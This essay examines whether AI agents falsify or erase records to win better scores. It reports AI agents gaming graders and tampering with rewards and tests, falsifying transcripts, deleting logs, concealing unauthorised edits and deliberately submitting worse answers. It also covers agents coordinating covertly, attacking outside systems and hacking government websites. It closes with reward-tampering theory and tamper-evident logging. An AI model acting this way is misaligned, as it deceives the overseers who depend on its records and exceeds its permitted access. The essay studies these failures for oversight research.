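In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave four such agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent change its observations before it receives them. They argue that a reward-seeking agent would use the box to show itself the maximum reward all the time. If it expected an average reward of 0.5 out of 1 without the box, it would use the box this way by the time it was about 67% sure that the box existed. An agent that tries to predict its observations would feed itself a predictable sequence. An agent with a goal would show itself whatever observations count as success.

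The goal-seeking agent is the most instructive of these, because its goal depends on its whole history of observations. This is still not a historical value in Nozick's sense, because the observations are only a record of what happened in the world, and the box lets the agent falsify that record as it comes in. The fourth agent has the goal of learning as much as possible about its environment. It would not keep using the box, because invented observations would teach it nothing about the world beyond the box.

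Orseau and Ring later considered changes to what an agent has already stored, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012). They call a memory *true* if it has one entry for every step so far and has only ever been added to. Any other memory is *counterfeit*. An agent can sometimes recognise a counterfeit because it contains an action the agent would never have taken, but not always. Suppose the environment lets the agent record a stretch of new steps, deletes the second half, changes the last remaining observation, and repeats this forever. The memory always looks like a normal history to the agent, while the number of lost steps keeps growing.

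A reliable clock would reveal missing steps. Even so, Orseau and Ring argue that some environments could replace the memories of reward-seeking and prediction-seeking agents any number of times, because those agents eventually become predictable enough for someone to write a plausible past for them. They think the knowledge-seeking agent could be fooled only a limited number of times. They acknowledge that this argument has a gap and is not a proof. Their companion paper, *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), warns that an agent that overlooks the possibility of such changes may tend towards very risky behaviour.

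In these models the environment alters the memory, but an agent that can influence its environment may be able to arrange the alteration itself. Whether it would want to depends on what it values. Suppose an agent remembers ten occasions on which it should have asked permission, and it asked on nine of them. If it values the share of remembered occasions on which it asked, it can raise its score from 0.9 to 1 by forgetting the one on which it didn't. This benefits the agent if the score is calculated from its memory afterwards and the gain outweighs the harm of not knowing what it has forgotten, which may well include repeating the mistake. An agent that knows its own habits benefits less, because if it knows that it deletes only embarrassing memories, it can guess what a gap means.

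An agent that values what happened has nothing to gain from forgetting. When it compares a future in which it forgets with one in which it remembers, it asked on nine occasions out of ten in both. Forgetting would make it believe that it had asked every time, but it does not want a false belief. Some of the remedies for reward tampering that Everitt and colleagues have proposed also have an agent judge possible futures by its present standards. Forgetting would also stop the agent from making amends. Nozick's theory includes a principle for correcting past injustices, and nobody can apply it without knowing what the injustices were. An agent with historical values therefore has a reason to protect its records, including those that reflect badly on it.

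The same question came up on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on a post called *utility versus reward function partial equivalence*. One reader imagined a world better than ours that an agent could reach only by killing everyone and replacing them with happier people. The reader worried that an agent that values only the state of the world would do this and then erase its memory of the past. The reply was that erasing the memory would help only an agent that wants to *believe* that things are going well. I think that is right, but it doesn't address the killing. An agent that values only the final state has no reason to object to how the better world came about, whether or not it remembers, because it would have to value the sequence of events itself to object.

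A real agent's behavior may not reveal which kind of values it has. Some agents have sought a reset that would also have wiped their memory, but that alone doesn't show whether they wanted to forget or only wanted the reset.

### Are identical final states equally good?

A serious objection to path-dependent value starts with two worlds that are exactly alike now and differ only in their past. Whatever can happen in one from now on can happen in the other, with the same probability. Nobody will ever be better or worse off because of the difference, so it is hard to see why anyone should prefer one world to the other. This way of thinking is common. Nozick describes all of welfare economics as a theory of principles under which only the current distribution matters.

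Nozick's examples don't fully answer this objection, because two worlds with identical *distributions* can still differ in other ways. A world with a convicted murderer in it also contains court files and grieving relatives. Suppose instead that a thief destroys every trace of the theft, including everyone's memory of it. If identical states are equally good in every respect, then this thief has become the rightful owner of the goods, though he wouldn't have if he had left traces. I find that very hard to accept. A defender of the objection could reply that once every trace has gone, nobody has any reason to treat the goods as stolen. That may be true of what people should do afterwards, given what they know, but it doesn't follow that the thief did nothing wrong.

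Another response is that worlds with different pasts were never identical. The LessWrong post applies this to the agent's own past by defining a world to include the agent's full history of observations. It then proves that, for runs of a fixed, finite length, valuing histories and valuing worlds lead to the same choices. The definition is legitimate, but it makes the objection empty, because two runs with different histories can no longer end in the same world. It also doesn't help anyone who runs a final-state check, since the files on a computer are not a world in this sense.

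The work of Bowling and colleagues suggests that path-dependent preferences need not be inconsistent or leave anyone who has them open to exploitation by a clever trader. Their axioms of rational choice apply to histories directly, and one can rank histories as consistently as final states. *Why Not Subagents?*, another forum post, recalls a related argument that traders who each pursue their own consistent goals can form a market that nobody can exploit. The market has no single goal, because what it will accept depends on earlier trades. This is a different sort of path dependence, but it is another reason not to equate path dependence with irrationality.

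I think the better reply to the objection is that the agent chooses before the outcome exists, while a reviewer judges it afterward. An agent deciding whether to ask permission knows which history it is about to create, so a preference about histories can guide its choice even if nobody will ever be able to tell the difference. A reviewer who later finds identical states from an honest run and from a run in which the agent cheated and erased the evidence has to give both the same score, whatever the reviewer values, unless a record has survived somewhere else.

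## Do AI agents destroy or alter records to get a better score?

Some have tried to, including AI agents at OpenAI that spent days in July 2026 looking for ways to falsify or erase the transcripts of their own runs because they believed a grader would read them. About a hundred of them made a transcript show something that had not happened. This did not improve their scores, because the grader never looked at the transcripts.

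The most detailed account comes from METR. Two of its staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in August. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models and could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

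### An impossible task and an imaginary check

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can break into a program through one specified flaw. Each program guards a *flag*, arbitrary data that serves as proof of the break-in. The instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail for using any other approach.

Many of the tasks had no solution because the specified flaw did not give access to the flag. METR estimates that this was true of 30–40% of the programs. ExploitGym's developers had not intended to include unsolvable tasks, but it is often hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later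 discussed with one another.

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal system. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything, which was enough to pass a check that looked only at the flag.

The agents thought that submitting the right flag was not enough. Some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, which says that to pass, an agent must submit the right flag and must have obtained it through the specified flaw. They inferred that a model would read their transcripts to find out how they had obtained the flag. However, OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the flag. Some agents kept attacking outside systems days after they had found the correct flag, and OpenAI reports that none of this effort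 improved their scores.

In terms of the earlier worked example, nobody reviewed any passing runs, but the agents acted as if someone would review them all. This mistake contributed to an attack by about 700 agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR used an AI model to classify why 100 agents had joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the grader. If the agents had known how the grader worked, they would probably have submitted their flags and left their transcripts alone. OpenAI would then have recorded false passes, but with accurate transcripts of how the agents got them.

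### How many agents altered their transcripts

The investigators' main counts come with different limits.

| Finding by METR | Count | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on the main message board | About 1,200 | Agents also used a few other channels |
| Transcripts studied | About 1,300 | Most lack a small part of the agent's activity |
| Agents clearly interested in altering their transcripts | At least 20% | The search used a narrow definition; looser ones gave about 50%, but included other tampering with the grader |
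| Transcripts with falsified results | At least 96, or about 7% | The search missed some cases that the investigators knew of |
| Agents that removed past evidence from these transcripts | None found | A successful removal might leave no trace |

All the falsified results that the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, the transcript shows a test word in place of a command's real output. The investigators found no agent that had used a false result to pass its task. Many agents may have run out of time, because a large share of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. The investigators suspect that an outside process shut them down.

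The percentages describe an unusual group of agents. The investigators selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board, and most of those agents had reached it because they were stuck on impossible tasks. If no other agent among the tens of thousands in the experiment tampered with a transcript, the overall share would be below 1%. METR did not study the others, so the real share could be higher.

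The 96 cases were also not independent. At least a dozen agents helped develop methods of falsifying results, which nearly a hundred then copied from the message board. One coordinating agent devoted more than 15% of its assignments to manipulating transcripts, a larger share than that topic had on the board overall. Still, at least three agents seem to have falsified results before anyone advertised a method, so the idea did not come from a single agent.

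In some of these experiments, agents risked disabling their own runs. One agent warned the others to stop a particular test after the volunteers fell silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before that warning, the most in any five-minute interval for hours, although the investigators did not confirm why. The condition worked out earlier compares an agent's own gain from erasure with its own loss, so it would not predict that an agent would risk its run to find a method for others to use, as some of these agents did.

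Other agents on the board urged those that expected to fail to volunteer for several kinds of risky experiments, arguing that their scores were already worthless. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early to gather information about the grader, reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent may therefore be more willing to take other risks if it believes that a record it cannot remove will cause it to fail.

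### Deleting evidence that already existed

The agents called themselves "poisoned" once they had seen a flag that they had not obtained through the specified flaw. They thought the grader would search the transcript for the flag's first appearance and fail them, however convincing their later work looked. They could falsify a result to make their success look legitimate, but this would not remove the earlier entry. Some agents warned newcomers not to look at the flags for their own tasks, so that their transcripts would contain no such entry.

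Many poisoned agents tried to remove the evidence. They could reach some log files on the machines where they worked, and they often edited or deleted them. This did not affect the transcripts that METR studied, because OpenAI produced those by a separate mechanism. The agents usually suspected that their efforts were futile. One that deleted files anyway reasoned, "External scorer likely still sees raw, but perhaps deletion helps."

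That reasoning makes sense if the agent loses little by deleting the logs. In the worked example it loses 0.01, so if it is certain there will be a review, deletion is worthwhile when it has slightly more than a 1% chance of working. Developers should therefore expect agents to delete the logs they can reach, even when a safe copy exists and the agents think there probably is one.

Some agents hoped for a reset of the machine. Resets happened occasionally, removing the most recent part of the transcript and returning the agent's memory to an earlier state. One poisoned agent considered causing a reset to get a "clean transcript". It would also have lost its memory of that period, though its messages on the board would have survived. Its stated aim was the transcript, and nothing suggests that it wanted to forget. Other agents wanted resets because they hoped to get an easier program to attack.

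The investigators found no evidence that any agent caused a reset on purpose. They might have missed a success, since a reset removes the record of what led up to it, but the agents had discussed a long series of failed attempts on the board. After a reset, one agent found messages it had written but did not remember sending. Orseau and Ring's theoretical agents could lose part of their memories without noticing, but this agent noticed because the messages had survived outside its memory.

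### Whom the agents meant to fool

In the cases METR saw, whenever agents explained why they wanted to alter their transcripts, they said they wanted to fool the automated grader and did not mention fooling people. Agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but they reasoned about hiding from humans only rarely and weakly. The clearest exceptions involved Hugging Face, where agents gave malicious changes bland and misleading descriptions.

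Some evidence supports taking the agents' stated motive at face value. They wrote openly about cheating and breaking into systems they knew were off limits, and a search for signs that they had disguised their reasoning found none. One agent did question whether editing its transcript was ethical, and in the same passage it worried that someone or something would probably detect the edit.

The agents also left their plans to deceive the grader in their reasoning, where a grader with access to the full transcript would have seen them. An agent that had thought the plan through should have hidden its reasoning too. The investigators are not sure why the agents didn't. One of their suggestions is that the agents had learned in training not to worry about graders reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If so, the agents planned the tampering, but habits from training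 shaped which parts of the record they thought worth falsifying.

Training had encouraged some related behaviour. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating, such as searching for hidden files or evaluation code, became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. It also found that the training reinforced this cheating. This helps explain why the agents looked for shortcuts, but it does not show that training ever rewarded an agent for altering a transcript.

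The main weakness in the evidence on motive is that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the incident, to read the transcripts. They did so because many transcripts run to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they cannot rule out that the model misled them.

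An agent's motive helps predict what it will do next. An agent that alters its transcript only to satisfy a grader should have no reason to do so once it learns that no grader reads it, but an agent that is hiding something from people still would. The motive makes little difference to anyone who later relies on the records. METR's investigators had to work with transcripts that contained false results, even though the agents had meant those results for a reader that did not exist.

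### Concealment by Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released to a small group of customers in April, describes a case involving a single agent. The model found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then took further steps to keep those edits out of the version history.

The model kept the entry from being recorded in the version history, which may be harder to notice than a deletion because it leaves no gap. The extra steps it took are hard to explain except as concealment, so an accident is much less likely than if a log had simply gone missing. Developers are the usual readers of a version history, so the omission could have misled them whether or not the model had them in mind.

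In another case from the same document, the model accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a forbidden method. Instead of reporting this, it tried to solve the question independently and reasoned that its final answer should not be too accurate. An implausibly good answer can be evidence of a shortcut, just as a log can. The model was willing to submit a worse answer to avoid leaving that evidence, whereas simply deleting a log would not make the answer worse.

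Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports active concealment "in rare cases with previous versions of the model". Anthropic also saw a willingness to take actions it considers misaligned to complete difficult tasks. It does not think this greatly raises the risk of seriously harmful actions, and it found no clear deception unrelated to the task at hand when it monitored training.

"Rare" can only mean rare among the cases that Anthropic detected. Anthropic argues that it is not missing much, because it believes its earlier models could not reliably hide misaligned goals across heavy use, so a consistent pattern would have produced warning signs. It gives this argument less weight for Mythos Preview than for earlier models, because the jump in ability was larger. The argument also applies only to lasting hidden goals, and a model could conceal an occasional forbidden edit without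 having such a goal.

### Missing records with no known motive

Outside investigators often have to work without the agent's reasoning. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) at the digital forensics firm Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours studying public traces of OpenAI agents that had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September. The agents seem to have been assigned to look up public statistics, possibly as part of an evaluation. When they had trouble getting the data, they used outside services to get around the limits on their web access.

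Some of these workarounds erased records or made them inaccessible. The team found that agents had reached test versions of some websites, where, as far as the team knows, the data was public. Because of the missing records, the team could not rule out that the agents had also seen sensitive data.

Press coverage made deliberate concealment sound more certain than Asymmetric did. The Straits Times headlined its article *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026), but the article also states that Asymmetric could not determine whether the concealment was deliberate. In Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, the firm's co-founder Pippa Thompson says only that deliberate concealment is possible. The other possibility was that the constraints of a test had led to the same behaviour.

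It is quite plausible that the missing records were a side effect of how the agents got the data. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026) reports that Asymmetric suggested limits on web access may have pushed the agents into increasingly elaborate workarounds. An agent that fetches data through a temporary mailbox or a private account leaves fewer public traces, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

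People can also delete an agent's traces. Majid and colleagues reproduce a wiki page on which an agent had asked for help with Australian prescription data. An administrator later deleted the page, and the team could read it only because someone had preserved a copy. An investigator who didn't know that an administrator had deleted the page might easily have blamed the agent.

### Telling concealment from accident

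A record can be missing for several reasons, so investigators need evidence that helps distinguish between them. The most direct evidence is an agent's written reasoning. The agents in ExploitGym explained what they were doing and why. Asymmetric could not check whether the agents it studied had ever mentioned hiding anything, because it had only public data. Written reasoning is still incomplete evidence, since Thaman's runs showed that models do not always explain a shortcut in writing, and they may also not mention some erasures.

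When an agent's reasoning is missing, its actions can help show why it removed or changed a record. If an agent deleted logs after shortcuts but kept them after honest runs, or went to extra effort to remove one incriminating line, that would be hard to explain as tidying up. The Mythos Preview case is fairly convincing because the model did additional work that the edit itself did not require.

A developer could test whether expecting review causes tampering by giving many agents the same tasks, telling half of them that a grader will read their transcripts, and truthfully telling the other half that none will. If tampering is more common in the first half, the expectation of review causes it. The ExploitGym incident does not allow this comparison, because the false belief spread across the message board along with the methods. The experiment would not show whether the agents had worked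 out a plan or had learned in training to react that way to any mention of a grader, but repeating it at different stages of training might show which.

### What the known cases leave out

All these cases were discovered because some evidence survived. An agent that erased its records completely would not appear in any of the counts, so the known cases overrepresent failed and clumsy attempts.

METR could test for some kinds of missing evidence because the message board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. It picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for their origin. It traced 93 to the exact action that had sent them, and nearly all the rest to a likely sender. Large deletions from the transcripts would have left many more messages without a source. The test would have missed a small deletion that did not involve a message.

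The investigators also argue that the tests they found were far cruder than tampering good enough to hide itself. If any agent had become that skilled, they would expect to see attempts of intermediate quality. This argument is reasonable for the period they studied, when agents were still sharing and improving their methods in the open. It is weaker for the following week, July 13 to 19, when agents gained much deeper access to OpenAI's own systems and the investigators had no transcripts. They cannot rule out that agents edited records then, including the message board, which OpenAI copied on July 20.

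Investigators' findings also depend on what they search for. An early search for deception missed the falsified results. The investigators discovered them in follow-up work and added a dedicated search only on their third visit, after which they found the 96 cases. Other developers may have few reports of altered transcripts because they have never run such a search. Published cheating rates, such as those from NIST and Thaman, do not show how often agents tamper with records, because they count shortcuts, and an agent can take a shortcut without tampering with a log.

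The incident's conditions also limit how far it applies elsewhere. OpenAI ran these evaluations with reduced safeguards and without the monitoring of written reasoning it used on much of its other work. In a later test, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and harness of its public product. It reported no similar figure for altering transcripts. To estimate how often agents alter transcripts in ordinary use, developers would have to count the runs in which an agent had something to hide, could reach the record and expected someone to read it. They would then have to determine in how many of those runs the agent left the record alone.

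## Is destroying records a kind of reward tampering?

An agent that deletes a log is tampering with its reward if the scoring program uses that log to work out the score. If nobody reads the log, deleting it cannot change the reward. The distinction matters because some of the remedies researchers have designed for reward tampering leave the incentive to destroy records unchanged.

### How to draw an incentive

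*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021; first posted in 2019) uses *causal influence diagrams* to work out when an agent has a reason to tamper. In these diagrams, a square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for the reward it is trying to maximise, and a circle for anything else that can vary. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

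An agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring something about if it can do so and would earn more reward as a result. On the diagram, this requires a chain of arrows that starts at a decision, passes through that thing and ends at the reward. An agent may lack the goal even when the chain exists, since a scoring program can receive a log and ignore it. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved that no test based on the diagram alone can rule out more cases, because wherever the chain exists, at least one environment with that diagram gives the agent the goal.

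If an item can affect the reward only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence the item is to make it more informative. For example, an agent's private notes affect the reward only through what the agent does after reading them, so the agent has a reason to keep them accurate.

### Three ways to tamper with a reward

Everitt and colleagues use a small grid world to illustrate tampering. In it, an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area, where the designers want only diamonds.

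In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the program that turns information about the world into a reward. One version of the grid has tiles that switch the reward for a rock between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent does best by making rocks worth +1 and then collecting both rocks and diamonds.

*Feedback tampering* is a form of reward function tampering in which the agent interferes with how people train or correct the reward program. Suppose the program rewards rocks by mistake, and a user will fix it if the agent passes by. The agent can keep getting reward for rocks by avoiding the user.

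In *input tampering*, the agent changes the information that goes into the program rather than the program itself. In the grid world, it can cover its camera lens with pictures of diamonds.

An agent can also earn an unintended reward without tampering. Take the company that wants its error log to show no errors after an update. An agent that causes a fault and deletes the log is tampering with its input, because it breaks the link between faults and log entries. An agent that never runs the update is instead exploiting a badly written requirement, since the log accurately shows no errors.

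The definition of input tampering excludes normal variation that designers expect, such as a camera's view changing when the agent turns its head. Deleting old logs on a schedule is also normal in many computer systems. Deleting a log is therefore input tampering only if the check was not designed to handle it, so classifying a deletion requires knowing what the designers assumed.

### Who reads the record?

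The same deletion can belong to different chains of arrows:

| Reader of the record | Chain from the deletion | What the deletion amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring program | Deletion → record → score | Input tampering |
| Reviewers who can change this run's score | Deletion → record → verdict → score | Input tampering, with people as part of the scorer |
| Developers who correct the reward function | Deletion → record → corrected reward function → later rewards | Closest to feedback tampering |
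| The agent | Deletion → record → the agent's later decisions → score | Usually a loss for the agent |
| Nobody | Deletion → record | A side effect |

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a real case in which the scoring program read the log. The system improves coding agents by letting them rewrite their own code. In one experiment, its developers wanted to stop a model from faking tool calls by writing out a command and its result without running anything. They had a marker placed beside each genuine call in the log, so a marker in the model's own text showed that it had faked a call. One agent removed the markers, against its instructions, and got a perfect score of 2.0 without solving the problem. The best agent that had not gamed the score reached 1.67.

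The detector still worked as written, but its input no longer showed what it was supposed to show. The new log did record tool calls in another format, so a person reading it could still have found them. It is hard to tell whether the agent meant to hide the calls from the detector, because the developers had not let the agent see the detection code. They report that agents gamed the score more often when they could see that code.

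Input tampering can backfire if the agent relies on the same information as the scorer. For example, an agent that tapes pictures over its camera lens can't see where it is going. Everitt and colleagues point out that this deterrent disappears if the agent and the scorer have separate sources of information. Logs are often separate in this way, so an agent that still has its own messages and tool results in its context can delete a log file without losing anything it needs.

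When developers use a record to correct the reward function, deleting it helps the agent only if the agent is still collecting rewards after the correction would have been made. This is true of the agent in the grid world, but a coding agent that receives one score at the end of its run gains nothing by preventing a correction next week unless it also aims to influence how later agents are scored. Training that rewards each run separately does not encourage that aim.

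An agent may also be mistaken about what determines its reward. The ExploitGym agents that METR studied were attempting input tampering when they altered their transcripts, but the actual grader didn't use the transcripts, so the edits could only be side effects.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

Everitt and colleagues describe several designs for agents that would have no reason to tamper. In the simplest, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-rewriting programs, the agent judges possible futures by its current reward function. Let Sₜ be the state at time t, Θₜ the reward function in force at that time, and k the present. An ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future times, while this agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ). It gains nothing by installing a reward function that gives higher rewards, because it would still judge the result by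 the current one.

This does not protect a log that the scorer reads, because the current reward function already gives full reward to a future in which the error log is empty.

If developers read the log to correct the reward function, the result depends on whether the agent considers how a correction would change its later behaviour. An agent that does so has a reason to prevent the correction, because the changed behaviour would score worse under its current reward function. In the grid world, such an agent avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If its reward function rewarded shortcuts, it would have a reason to erase any log that might lead developers to fix the function. Judging plans by the current reward function, a remedy for one kind of tampering, would then give the agent a motive for another.

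The alternative is an agent that plans as if it would always follow today's reward function, even though a correction may change its behaviour later. In the grid world, this agent gathers diamonds as intended, without avoiding the user or touching the tiles. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent has no reason to influence its future reward function, provided that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions and rewards only states of the world. It would therefore have no reason to erase a log just to prevent a correction. But people who read an incriminating log may also undo the agent's work or shut it down. Today's reward function would rate those outcomes badly too, so the agent could still have a reason to erase the log.

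### Learning that the agent cannot steer

In another approach, *direct learning*, the agent tries to satisfy the intended reward function, which it does not know, and treats people's feedback as evidence about it. Under assumptions similar to those above, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. It might then have a reason to keep its logs, since reviewers who know what happened give more useful feedback.

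The weak point is how the agent interprets feedback. Nobody can observe the intended reward function directly, so the designers have to specify how feedback relates to it, and a mistake in that specification can be serious. For example, an agent that treats praise as equally good evidence whether or not the reviewer saw the full log will draw the wrong conclusion from praise given after a log has gone missing.

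*Counterfactual* learning avoids some of this difficulty. The agent estimates what reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and pursues that reward function. Deleting a log does not change what people would have done in that imagined run. However, the agent may also ignore a real correction that people would not have made there. Suppose its log reveals a shortcut that nobody had thought of, and the developers change the reward function to forbid it. Under the harmless policy, the agent would not have taken the shortcut and the developers would not have made the correction, so the agent might not learn from it even though the log survived.

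Both approaches protect the choice of reward function, but they don't guarantee that the function receives accurate information. Even if the agent correctly learns that people want an error-free update, when the system checks for errors by searching a log, the agent can increase its reward by deleting the log.

### Rewarding what the agent believes

A reward function that takes the agent's whole history as its input can penalise a deletion, because the deletion is one of the actions in that history. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed policy reliably does the task, a history-based reward function can avoid input tampering by rewarding the agent only for following that policy. They acknowledge that this is impractical, since anyone who could write such a function could write the policy instead. A real system would also have to get the history from a record, so the remedy would work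 only if that record were already protected from tampering.

Bill Hibbard proposed basing the reward on the agent's own belief about the state of the world. Suppose an agent's reward is the probability it assigns to having broken nothing. When it breaks a customer's file, it knows what it did, so its reward is 0. Deleting the log does not make it less sure, so the reward stays at 0.

For this to work, the reward function has to decode the agent's belief correctly. One model might store 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while another stores it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour in the second. The agent's observations must also reveal whether it has done the task. If it breaks a file and its observations never show the damage, it receives nearly the full reward.

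Belief-based rewards deal with false inputs, but they do not stop an agent from resisting corrections to its reward function. Everitt and colleagues therefore combine them with an agent that plans as if its current reward function would stay in place. Under their assumptions, the combined agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with either the function or its inputs. They call turning such designs into practical algorithms an important next step, so the result does not describe existing agents.

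### What happens if the agent loses its memory

In this model, each belief follows from the previous belief, the latest action and the new observation, so no action can simply overwrite a belief. But as Orseau and Ring stress, a real agent's memory is part of its environment. Most of the information a language-model agent has about its current run is in the text the harness gives it at each step. If part of that text disappears, the agent's belief may change.

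Suppose that 2% of runs in the example break a file. An agent that has broken one and then loses all memory of the run would think it 98% likely that nothing was wrong, so its reward would rise from 0 to 0.98.

The agent has a reason to forget if it plans by predicting what it will actually believe afterwards, but not if it uses its present belief in every imagined future, as in the equations of Everitt and colleagues. However, planning the second way only keeps the agent from choosing to forget. If training calculates the reward from whatever the agent believes at the end of the run, runs in which it happens to lose the memory of a broken file get more reward, and training would reinforce whatever action caused the loss.

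Orseau and Ring also consider an agent that treats its memory as evidence of what sort of environment produced it, rather than as fact. Suppose agents break a file in 2% of runs and always wipe their memories afterward, while 1% of the other runs lose their memories by accident. An agent that knows these rates and notices a gap should assign a probability of 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01), or about 67%, to having broken a file. Its reward is then 0.33, which is far below 0.98 but still better than the 0 it would receive if it remembered breaking the file.

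### Tampering and concealment in experiments

In early experiments, a language model tampered with its reward, sometimes concealing it and sometimes not. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained the model on a series of tasks it could exploit in increasingly serious ways, starting with flattering users' political views and later altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward, a situation it had not been trained on. The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in 7 of those it also altered the tests that checked the reward code. A model that had not been trained on the series never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials.

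Rewriting the reward is reward function tampering. Altering the tests is closer to feedback tampering, because it makes people less likely to notice the change and reverse it. Deleting a log of the edit would have served the same purpose. A model can also tamper with its reward without hiding the evidence, as it did in 38 trials. These results are old and come from an artificial setting, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

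In Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues), researchers taught a model about ways to cheat in real coding environments from the company's own training, then trained it in those environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations that the training had not covered. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it deliberately weakened the tool in 12% of runs. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, this wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, even though the model kept cheating.

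A weakened detector can have the same effect as a deleted log, because nobody finds the evidence even though it survives. The earlier calculation showed that, on average, training does not encourage deletion if deletion leaves the reward unchanged. But it did not account for a model that learns to take shortcuts and becomes more inclined to hide things as a result, which could lead it to erase records. The Anthropic study makes this plausible, although sabotaging a detector is not the same as deleting a log, and the researchers had deliberately introduced the model to cheating.

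### Where fixing one problem leaves the other

Atinafu and Cohen kept agents from tampering with their scores by using a clean copy of the evaluation code. They also tested a second defence, which blocked access to the test data during training. A scripted attacker that tried both kinds of cheating succeeded at one of them in every run when only one defence was in place, but never succeeded against both defences together. Locking the evaluation code increased the median running time by about 25–31% for ordinary agents.

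The ordinary agents often edited the evaluation code, but this does not show how often agents set out to cheat, because the study counted any edit to that code as an attempt and used small models that were already old. The researchers recorded no attempts to read the test data, but the file-access log can miss files that an agent opens through a separate program.

The access log matters because locked evaluation code cannot detect leaked answers. An agent that has seen the test data may achieve high accuracy, and the unaltered code will calculate that accuracy correctly. Only a record of what the agent read will show how it reached that accuracy. If evaluators reject such runs when they find them, the agent gains by erasing the log, and locking the evaluation code does not prevent this. Everitt and colleagues also doubt that isolating the reward process will keep working as agents become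 more capable.

Agents that rewrite their own harness can damage the evaluation and the records separately. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) describes an edit that replaces a correctly calculated accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. The researchers used an AI model to search published runs of five systems, and it flagged harmful edits in all five. In the Darwin Godel Machine runs, 30% of the 166 findings concerned recording, while in the HyperAgents runs, 59% of the 425 findings concerned evaluation. Some edits from the first ten rounds of self-improvement were still present in the final best agent, 80 to 100 rounds later.

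The exact shares are doubtful. In tests with planted edits, the auditing model found 75% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. It identified the affected function for only 40% of all the harmful edits. Wang and colleagues also classify edits without considering intent or whether the score improved, so some of the findings may be ordinary bugs.

Protecting the records does not prevent reward tampering either. Even if the log is accurate, an agent that rewrites its reward function keeps the higher reward until somebody reads the log and acts on it. If the scorer reads the log directly, protecting the log can solve both problems. If the agent in *Darwin Godel Machine* had been unable to change the code that wrote the markers, it could not have raised its score by removing them, and the record of its tool calls would have stayed intact.

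## Do logs that cannot be altered remove the incentive?

Logs that cannot be altered remove the incentive to erase, provided the agent knows it can't succeed, but they often leave the incentive to take the shortcut. In the worked example, with reviewers examining 30% of passing runs, an agent that cannot erase its record averages 0.665 from the shortcut, against 0.60 from honest work. Most protected logs let a reader detect an alteration afterwards but don't prevent it, and they don't help with events that never reached the log.

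### Append-only storage and hash chains

The simplest protection is to keep the log where the agent can't change it. An *append-only log* accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or remove old ones. If software enforces this rule on the agent's own machine, an agent with administrator rights may be able to switch it off. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that cryptography can't prevent deletion either. Preventing deletion requires write-once hardware, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. The astronomer Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. A machine with a fast and reliable connection can instead send each entry immediately to a trusted computer.

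If the log has to stay on a machine that the agent might control, developers can make it *tamper-evident*, so that later changes can be detected. They usually do this with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code called a *hash*. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same hash. In a *hash chain*, the logging program computes each hash from the new entry and the previous hash, so every hash depends on all the entries so far.

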